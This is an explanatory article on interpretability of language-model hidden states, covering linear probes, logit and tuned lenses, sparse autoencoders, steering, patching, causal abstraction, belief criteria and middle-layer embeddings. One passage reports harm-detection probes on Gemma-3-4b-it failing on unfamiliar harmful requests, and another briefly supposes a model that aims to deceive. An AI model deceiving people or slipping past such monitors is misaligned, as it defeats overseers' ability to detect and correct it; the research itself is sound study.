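# Hidden states in the middle layers of language models: what they encode about meaning, logic and hallucination

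## Hidden states and the tools for reading them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The network represents the text as lists of numbers, which it rewrites in a series of steps called layers. A hidden state is the list that represents one piece of the text after a given layer. These states are called hidden because they lie between input and output, where a user never sees them, but anyone with a copy of the model can record them all.

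Since the mid-2010s, hidden states have been one of the main subjects of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Researchers record the states while a model processes many texts, then look for regularities. With fairly simple tools, they have found traces of grammar, meaning, logical form, and whether an answer is made up. The significance of these traces is less clear, because the model may never use a property that researchers can read from its hidden states, and an observer may learn nothing from that property that the model's answer did not already show.

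### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models are decoder-only transformers. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two such models complete short prompts like "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or a fragment, but this example treats each of its five words as one token. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for every vocabulary entry, and the row for "Music" becomes the starting vector at the second position. At this stage, the vector is the same in any text, except that older models add a code for its position.

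Each layer then adds two vectors to the state at each position. The first comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query from the state at "by" and compares it with keys computed from the states at "by" and every earlier word. It turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted mix of transformed states from those positions to the state at "by". A mask excludes later positions, so the state at "Beats" cannot draw on "owned". Each layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs. The second vector comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. It widens the state vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and brings the result back to the original width.

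Leaving aside some rescaling, the whole layer comes down to one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after l layers and f is everything the next layer contributes. Because of attention, f at any one position also depends on the states at earlier positions. Layers don't overwrite the state, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. Each layer reads from and adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The largest GPT-2 model, one of the two that Geva and colleagues studied, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the five-word prompt produces 240 hidden states, or 384,000 numbers, not counting the embeddings.

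To pick the next word, the model normalises the last layer's state at "by" and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If "Apple" has a logit of 5 and "Sony" a logit of 3, the output margin between them is 2, and "Apple" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Apple" is also a sum, with one term for each head and feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives several of the standard reading methods from that decomposition.

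### Probes and class means

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on labelled hidden states to predict the label of a new one. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the name for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. The probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, and training adjusts W and b but leaves the network unchanged. With two classes, this reduces to a single direction w and a score w·h + b. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on held-out pictures fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, with one slight rise along the way. No layer of such a network can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, but the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth.

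There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the states of one class, average the states of the other, and subtract: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. The method takes in two labelled sets and gives out a vector, with no training at all. Real states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a model has processed four true and four false statements and left these (invented) states:

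| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (4, 2) | 10 | 10 |
| true | (3, 3) | 9 | 12 |
| true | (4, 1) | 9 | 7 |
| true | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 |
| false | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| false | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| false | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| false | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 |

The true states average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 1). Projecting a state onto that direction means computing 2x + y. (A strict projection would also divide by the vector's length, but that wouldn't change the ranking.) The class means score 8 and 3. A threshold halfway between them, at 5.5, classifies six of the eight statements correctly. It misclassifies the true statement that scores 4 and the false one that scores 7.

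Unlike that 75% accuracy, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the threshold is set. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to diagnostic statistics, connects this interpretation to a 1982 result by Hanley and McNeil. Here, four true and four false statements make 16 pairs. The true statements that score 10, 9 and 9 each beat all four false ones, for 12 wins, and the one that scores 4 beats three of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. A tie would count as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5, and reversing the sign of the direction gives 1/16, so a value far below 0.5 indicates that the detector's sign is reversed.

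The last column of the table is for a different direction, (1, 3), which separates the classes perfectly with a threshold of 6.5. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, would find this direction, because on separable data it converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue that the difference of means is often a better guess at how the model represents truth. Suppose that truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression will tilt its boundary to cancel the interference, which helps it classify these examples but moves it away from the direction of truth. In their experiments on the LLaMA-2 models, the two methods classified about equally well, but changing states along the difference of means had a larger effect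 on the models' answers.

Perfect separation of the training examples is weak evidence that a hidden state encodes a property. When the state has more dimensions than the dataset has examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. The probe should therefore be judged by its score on held-out examples. Even a good score there shows only that the property can be decoded from the state, not that the model uses it.

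### Lenses and sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which require someone to decide in advance what to look for, the logit lens, introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state, producing a ranked list of tokens. When Geva and colleagues applied this projection to GPT-2's state at the end of the name "Iron Man", at 83% depth, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

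The trick relies on intermediate states having the same format as the final one, and often they do not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model with 32 layers, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. On two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes the state through a learned linear map and offset:

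TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Each layer gets its own A and b, which are trained to make the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than a true label, training does not push the lens to learn facts that the model lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still places the useful range of the plain logit lens in the final third of a network, so it is poorly suited to the middle layers. Both lenses translate a state only into predictions about the next token, but the state may well hold information that has no bearing on that token.

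A sparse autoencoder is a more ambitious tool, meant to list everything a hidden state contains. It is motivated by superposition, the conjecture that models fit more features into a state than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so that single entries of the vector represent several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small separate network that takes in a hidden state h, computes a much longer vector of feature activations a = σ(hW + b), and rebuilds the state as ĥ = aW′ + b′. The function σ is nonlinear and often sets negative entries to zero. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The result is a short list of active features, each with its own direction. Researchers then have to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate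 it.

In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the usual width of the dictionary as 16 to 128 times that of the model. For the large GPT-2, that would mean between 25,600 and 204,800 features at one layer. The reconstruction is never exact. Ferrando and colleagues report work in which the leftover error shifted the model's next-token probabilities much more than random noise did, so what the dictionary leaves out can matter to the model's predictions.

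### Changing a state during a run

All the tools so far only observe. Interventions change a hidden state while the model is running and record what happens to the output.

Steering replaces the hidden state h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a strength, and the output is the text the model then writes. The direction usually comes from a difference of means or from autoencoder features. Ferrando and colleagues report that subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. A variant removes a direction u of length 1 by replacing h with h − (h·u)u. If the direction also encodes some other property, steering changes that too.

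Patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the whole state from another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and recorded how strongly it preferred FALSE to TRUE. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored every hidden state. Then they repeated the Chicago run, each time replacing the state at one position and layer with its Toronto counterpart, and measured the change in the margin between TRUE and FALSE. Three clusters of states affected the margin. The first was over the city name, the second over the statement's last word and full stop, and the third at the end of the prompt, where the logit lens already shows the answer. They took the second cluster to hold the statement's truth value. That is a reasonable guess, but patching replaces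 everything in a state, so the effect could come from other information stored there.

Attention blocking, or attention knockout, cuts the connection between two positions without editing the states themselves. The experimenter sets the corresponding mask entries to minus infinity over a range of layers, so that one position gives the other zero attention weight, and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. This tests at which layers information moves between positions, whereas patching tests which states hold it. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 completes correctly and blocked nine layers at a time. Blocking the last position's attention to the subject (e.g. "Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers.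 Information about the relation thus seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

A knockout may disrupt the computation in ways unrelated to the missing information, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which blocks four layers at a time, pairs each cut with control cuts of other connections in the same layers. Results from one family of models may also not hold in another. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks to recall at the last token of the subject, whereas Geva and colleagues had concluded that early feed-forward blocks build up the subject's attributes in GPT-2.

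### Choices behind every result

A headline such as "a probe finds truth with 90% accuracy" leaves out at least three decisions the researchers made. The most obvious is which layer to probe. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, call the usual way of choosing a layer unprincipled. Many studies try every layer, which is fine as long as they use separate data to choose the best layer and to score it.

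Token position can matter just as much. Marks and Tegmark took their states from the full stop after each statement, at 38% depth in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they used the last word instead, the main variation among the states sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Other studies average the states over all tokens, which avoids relying on one position but dilutes a signal that is present at only a few positions.

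The choice of labels is the decision that readers most easily overlook. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, and the labelled property may be only one of several differences between them. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements about cities and similar topics. The true statements were mostly also the ones to which the model assigned high probability, and for LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log probability correlated at 0.85. When "not" was inserted into the sentences, the correlation became −0.63. A probe trained only on the statements without "not" could therefore be detecting likely text rather than truth.

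Researchers have used these tools to support three broad claims about intermediate layers. The first is that hidden states encode meaning partly independently of wording. Zhang and colleagues cite logit-lens work on multilingual models in which early layers follow the surface of the input language, middle layers handle content in a space closest to English, and the last layers return to the output language. The second, bolder claim is that hidden states reflect logical structure. According to Damirchi and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an argument's topic determines where its states lie, while its logical validity governs how they move from layer to layer. The third claim, which has the most immediate practical interest, is that hidden states differ enough between sound and made-up answers for a probe to detect hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or that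 the given source does not support.

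## What it takes for a hidden state to encode something

Researchers who write that a hidden state "encodes" a property can mean at least four things by it. Take a model that has to continue "The man with the children", an example that Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses. The next word should be "waves" and not "wave", because the subject is the singular "man" and not the nearer "children". Suppose someone claims that the hidden state at "children" encodes the number of the subject. The claim has several readings, and each needs its own test:

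| Reading | What it claims | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can predict the number from the state | The probe beats guessing on new sentences |
| Informative beyond the text | The state predicts the number better than the words alone do | The probe beats a similar predictor that sees only the words |
| Causal | The number in the state affects the output | Changing it makes "wave" more likely |
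| Representational | The state has the job of standing for the number | Where a wrong number in the state leads to a wrong verb, correcting the state corrects the verb |

A state can easily fit one of these readings but not another. The plural number of "children" can be decoded from the word's starting vector, before any layer has run, but that vector holds no information beyond which word it is. Adding enough random noise to a state will change the output, though the noise represents nothing.

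Experiments can measure the gap between the first two readings. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a strict baseline that included the prompt, the answer and statistics about how the model generated the answer. Adding hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another, even though hidden states alone detected errors well.

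### The argument from probing

Claims that go beyond decodability usually rest on an argument that papers seldom spell out:

1. A probe predicts property P from hidden states on new data.
2. So P is in the state.
3. So the model computed P.
4. So the model uses P.
5. So the model represents P, or knows it.

A probe's high accuracy on new data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "new data" is often more examples from the same dataset. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes meant to detect harmful requests. On Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, one probe scored 99.6% on examples like those in its training set but 29.5% on harmful requests from another collection, so it had learned to detect something other than harm.

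*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a similar failure with truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to separate true from false statements, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

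A probe should be tested on data that differs from its training set in whatever the probe might be exploiting, not just on a random held-out part of the data. For example, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) probed for the validity of arguments in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and tested each probe on a proof structure that was absent from its training set.

### What an unlimited probe could find

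Even if the probe passes every such test, P may not be in the state in any interesting sense, because the probe may have computed P itself. Suppose a model reads "The number is 8633" and a researcher probes for whether the number's smaller prime factor exceeds 80, which it does (8633 = 89 × 97). If different texts always leave different states, a powerful enough probe could recover the digits from the state, factor the number and answer correctly every time, even if the model never factored anything. The probe could do this after the first layer, and even in a network with random weights.

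Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this thought into a short proof. Let S be a sentence, h(S) its hidden states, and I mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

I(P; S) ≥ I(P; h(S)) ≥ I(P; S)

The left inequality holds because processing the sentence cannot add information about P, and the right one holds because anyone with the states could in principle reconstruct the sentence. The states therefore contain exactly as much information about P as the sentence does.

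Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a state that encodes a property and a probe that has merely learned the task. They argue that researchers should always pick the most accurate probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. The proof is sound under the mild assumption that the states are all distinct, but it makes step 2 of the argument trivially true. If every property of the text is in every layer's states, finding one there is no evidence that the model computed it. Pimentel and colleagues recognize this and urge the field to define how easy a property is to extract.

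### Limits on the observer

A definition was available that same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in an enemy's code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. To a reader without that computation they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes:

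I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach given X, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, which is roughly what people mean when they say a network has worked something out. Suppose a state holds two independent features, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Y is whether they match. The state determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0), and a linear probe can do no better than answer "50%" every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a layer then adds the product ab as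 a third entry, a linear probe can compute 1 − 2a − 2b + 4ab, which is 1 when the features match and −1 when they differ, so the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit.

Even a limited probe may have enough capacity to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were probing ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. These labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

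| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe scores a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it memorises so well that its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel and colleagues find it odd for a measure to favour probes that memorise poorly, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which suggested poor selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume, among other things, that success on them comes from the probe alone, yet a state that preserves the word's identity makes the random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore better read as inconclusive than as proof that the property is missing.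 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, reads it this way.

Control tasks work best when they reproduce a specific shortcut that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch them into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves that shortcut but removes any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

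Harding gives the best answer to how powerful the observer should be, treating probes as stand-ins for the later layers of the model. A probe is too strong if it extracts something that those layers could not. Linear probes are a reasonable first guess, because attention heads and feed-forward blocks both begin by applying linear maps to the normalised state. But Harding calls linearity a defeasible constraint, since many layers together can compute far more than one linear map.

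### Computed, or already in the words?

Even linearly usable information may have come straight from the input. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. The fastText vector reduces it to 0.39 bits and BERT's state to 0.23, a difference of only 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better in just five of eleven languages. In theory, its states carry at least as much information as the fastText vectors, because they identify the word, but probes trained on finite data sometimes failed to extract that information. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT did better in all eleven languages, though by 12% at most.

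A probe for parts of speech can score very high without showing that the model has analysed the sentence. A natural control is to subtract the score of a predictor that sees only the text, a comparison that has also exposed flawed hallucination benchmarks. Linear probes that improve with depth, as they did in ResNet-50, provide a second kind of evidence. But layers with random weights can also produce useful combinations of features, so a comparison with an untrained copy of the model is necessary.

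Together, these controls can provide good evidence that the trained model did some of the computation, but they don't show whether it computed P itself or something that usually accompanies P. To tell which, researchers need examples in which the two differ.

### Tests of use, and how they mislead

A probe can decode a property from a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that property, a warning for which Villuri and colleagues cite Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Showing that the model uses what it computes therefore calls for an intervention, and Harding specifies what an edit to the hidden state should do in the example of grammatical number. The edit should make every plausible probe for number less certain, while barely affecting probes for other properties, such as the grammatical structure of the sentence. The output should then get worse in the expected way. If the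 model gave "is" 99% and "are" 1% before the edit, something like 50% each afterwards would be good evidence that it uses number. A switch to 99% "was" would not, because "was" is also singular.

An edit along a single direction can pass such a test for the wrong reason. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mentions the risk of an "interpretability illusion", which Makelov and colleagues examined in a 2023 paper on subspace patching. This method replaces only the part of a state that lies along chosen directions. A state with two entries shows how the illusion can arise. Suppose the first entry is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and later layers don't use it. The second entry is always 0 in normal runs, but later layers use it as the score for a plural verb. A singular sentence then produces the state (−1, 0), and a plural one produces (1, 0).

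Patching along the direction (1, 1), which separates the two classes perfectly, replaces the singular state's component along that direction with the plural state's. This adds (1, 1) to the state, making it (0, 1), and raises the plural score from 0 to 1. Number can be read from the first entry, but the output depends only on the second, which is the same for both classes. The model therefore doesn't use this direction to track number, although the patch makes it look as if it does. Patching the whole state would give (1, 0) and leave the score at 0, which is a good reason to run both tests. The significance of the original illusion is disputed. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and a 2024 reply to it.

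Causal abstraction is a more ambitious test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the model's behaviour, then looks for an invertible recoding of the hidden state in which certain entries represent one of the algorithm's variables. To test this, the researcher replaces those entries with their values from a run on another input, converts the state back and lets the model finish. The swap succeeds if the model's output is what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

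Sutter and colleagues proved that if the recoding is unlimited, any algorithm matches any network under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different states, that for each possible output every layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network solves the task. Like an unlimited probe, a sufficiently complex recoding can recognise the input. It can then send each swap to a state that happens to yield the desired answer.

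Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With complex recodings, it almost perfectly matched untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were still random. With linear recodings, it came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

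There is good evidence that the complex recodings merely overfitted, since their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with new names. Causal tests should therefore require recodings to generalise, as is already required of probes. That requirement doesn't fully restore confidence in linear recodings, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Researchers still have to decide how much the recoding may do by itself, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance its complexity against its accuracy.

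### Representation and belief

A state can affect the output without representing anything in particular. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a serious theory must explain why a state represents one specific thing when it correlates with many. Philosophers often answer this by considering how later processes use the state and whether the state can be in error. Harding accordingly sets three criteria: the states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and a state must be able to misrepresent the property.

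A researcher can test whether a hidden state misrepresents something by correcting the state and checking whether the model's error becomes less likely. Suppose that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher attributes the error to a hidden state that represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, editing that state so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties alone, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Ordinary patching, which replaces the state with one from another sentence, is a weaker test because it assumes that the other state represents its own sentence correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out. If no edit can change one property without changing another, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of the two the state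 represents.

To call something a belief is to claim more. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it should treat a statement and its negation as opposites, agree across paraphrases, and work for compound sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it should work across subjects.
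- **Use:** the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a hidden state encodes truth, because "true" and "believed by most Westerners" pick out nearly the same sentences in any usable dataset. Coherence does not separate them either. Testing whether the model uses the state as truth is harder than the same test for grammar, where everyone knows which verb should follow. Shifting the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false might make a model choose a newspaper when asked what to carry in the rain. But a model that aims to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs, and its answers would look quite different.

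The experiment by Villuri and colleagues is a good case for applying all these standards. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a candidate conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half contained a single edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time. Yet a linear probe on its states at 64% depth separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so validity is clearly decodable. The AUROC was at most 0.60 up to 14% depth and reached about 0.95 by 57%, which suggests that the layers in between perform computation relevant to validity.

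Whether the state is informative beyond the text depends on the method used to analyze the text for comparison. A measure of word overlap scored 0.759 and a separate text encoder 0.642, both well below the probe of the small model's state. But when Villuri and colleagues probed a larger model, Phi-3.5-mini, on the same trials, they got 0.990. The small model's state would have no advantage over that baseline.

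The hidden state therefore meets Harding's information criterion, but the probe does not show that it meets the use criterion. The model's answer never varies, so a researcher who intervenes on the state would have to measure changes in the output margin, which tends to be higher for valid conclusions. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher could take trials in which the probe reads the wrong verdict, correct the state, and check whether the margin moves in the right direction.

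The candidate belief here would be that the conclusion follows from the premises. It does well on accuracy, at 89.8% with a fixed threshold. The probe also separates conclusions from their negations almost perfectly, which is one part of coherence, but it scores only 0.76 to 0.81 when the edit swaps one named thing for another. Uniformity has some support, since the probe works on unseen proof structures and the arguments cover 20 topics, but these are all the same kind of task. Villuri and colleagues still say that the model "knows" validity, because they define knowing as how well a linear observer can predict validity from a hidden state. The claim is true by that definition, but it only means that validity is decodable. Herrmann and Levinstein would also want evidence that the model uses this information.

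## Meaning in the middle layers

The semantic content of a text is what stays the same in a paraphrase or translation and changes when a small edit alters the message. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee turned down the plan" have nearly the same content. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its content. Turning "Alice lent Bob a book" into "Bob lent Alice a book" changes who owes whom a book, although the words are the same. The word "bank" has different meanings in "They fished from the bank" and "They borrowed from the bank".

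A hidden state that encodes meaning should therefore barely change under paraphrase or translation, but it should change under negation, swapped roles or a new sense of a word. Each half of this test is easy to pass alone, because a constant vector is stable under paraphrase and a plain list of tokens differs after every edit. The average of the words' starting vectors is a more serious baseline. It stays similar under many paraphrases because they share words, but it is identical for the two sentences about Alice and Bob (ignoring any position encoding), and it uses the same vector for both senses of "bank".

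### Which layers make the best embeddings

Programs that search or sort documents often represent each text as one vector, called an embedding, and treat texts with nearby vectors as similar. Embeddings from a language model usually come from its last layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer on 32 tasks that involved classifying texts, grouping similar ones and ranking candidates by relevance. Their models included the decoder-only transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and the non-transformer model Mamba. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near 50% depth. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the gain a little, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the best layers were often near the middle.

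Skean and colleagues explain the advantage by compression. To measure it, they stack the states of a prompt's tokens as the rows of a matrix Z and compute K = ZZᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of states. Dividing each eigenvalue of K by the sum of all of them gives shares pᵢ, and the prompt entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is high when the states spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. Two tokens with the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) give eigenvalues of 1 and 1, so the entropy is 1 bit. If both states are (1, 0), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the entropy is zero.

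In Pythia, prompt entropy dips in the middle layers and recovers towards the end. Skean and colleagues propose that the middle layers filter out incidental detail while keeping what matters, and that the last layers then specialise in predicting the next token. They link the dip to next-token training, partly because of a comparison of five existing image models. AIM, which was trained to predict the next patch of an image, had both the dip and its best accuracy at intermediate layers, while the other four kept improving up to the last layer. BERT is a problem for this account because its entropy stays high at every depth, yet its intermediate layers still outperform its last.

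Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip in entropy to a single token. In the middle layers of many models, the state at the first position, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, grows hundreds or thousands of times longer than the other states. In the two-token example, if the first state grows from (1, 0) to (10, 0) and the second stays at (0, 1), the eigenvalues become 100 and 1. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, although the two states are still perpendicular and the second has lost no information.

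To test what causes the dip in entropy, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. That contribution therefore causes the dip, which makes the dip poor evidence that the other tokens' states have lost detail. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression helps with embedding tasks, but their experiment doesn't show whether the dip causes the better embeddings.

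They did confirm the depth profile. On the same 32 tasks, with larger decoder-only models, the best layers were between 25% and 75% depth and outperformed early and late layers by 10% to 20%. But when they used the logit lens to turn each layer's states into next-token predictions, accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. Some of this difference may come from the methods, because a trained classifier can adapt to each layer's format, unlike the logit lens.

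### A peak in dimension

A second measure, intrinsic dimension, seems at first to contradict the idea of compression. It is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2. Researchers can estimate this number from the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far, which is twice as far on a line but only 7% farther in ten dimensions.

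Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five models with 32 layers each. They used the state at the last token of 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. The states had 4,096 numbers each, but their intrinsic dimension was on the order of tens. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began at around 20% depth and was mostly over by about 60%. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about 53% to 72%. The dimension stayed low throughout when they shuffled the tokens, and a Pythia model at the start of its training had no peak, so the peak seems to reflect what models learn to do with structured text.

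The information that probes can recover from the states changes at about the same depth. Before the peak, or as it begins, probes get worse at recovering the sentence's length and whether it contains particular words. Meanwhile, three other probes, which detect swapped neighbouring words, a word that is out of place, and two clauses in the wrong order, reach or approach their best accuracy. Their accuracy then stays fairly level, so the later layers retain this information.

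The two measures can both be right because they compare different sets of states. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, and the giant first state dominates it. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts and left out the first token. The states of different texts can become more varied even as the first token's state grows much larger than the others within each text.

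Across models and text collections, an earlier peak was associated with better next-token prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the depth at which the peak began and the average prediction error). This evidence is suggestive but rests on 15 combinations of model and text. Cheng and colleagues want experiments that constrain a layer's dimension and measure how much this harms the model.

### What embedding tasks leave out

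Grouping news stories by subject or recognising an angry review requires a vector to encode topic and tone, but often not who did what to whom. A layer could therefore score highest on the embedding benchmark without distinguishing Alice from Bob, or a claim from its denial. Cheng and colleagues' probes come closer to testing meaning, because a single swap of words changes the right answer, but a hidden state can encode that a sentence is odd without encoding what it means.

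Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested roles more directly. They paired sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation that lists Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. They then swapped the two names in the notation so that it no longer matched the sentence. They compared states using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An average of word vectors would score at chance on this test, because both versions of the notation contain the same words.

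Across 2,233 sentences, the sentence's hidden state was closer to the correct notation than to the version with the names swapped, and shuffling the notation's parts did not remove the effect. The test used no probe, so the result cannot come from a classifier that learned the task. The result does depend on the model, though, and BLOOM, the weakest of those tested, did little better than chance. In a related test, words such as "recipient" scored higher under the logit lens just before a name in that role, but only in Llama-3, not Llama-2.

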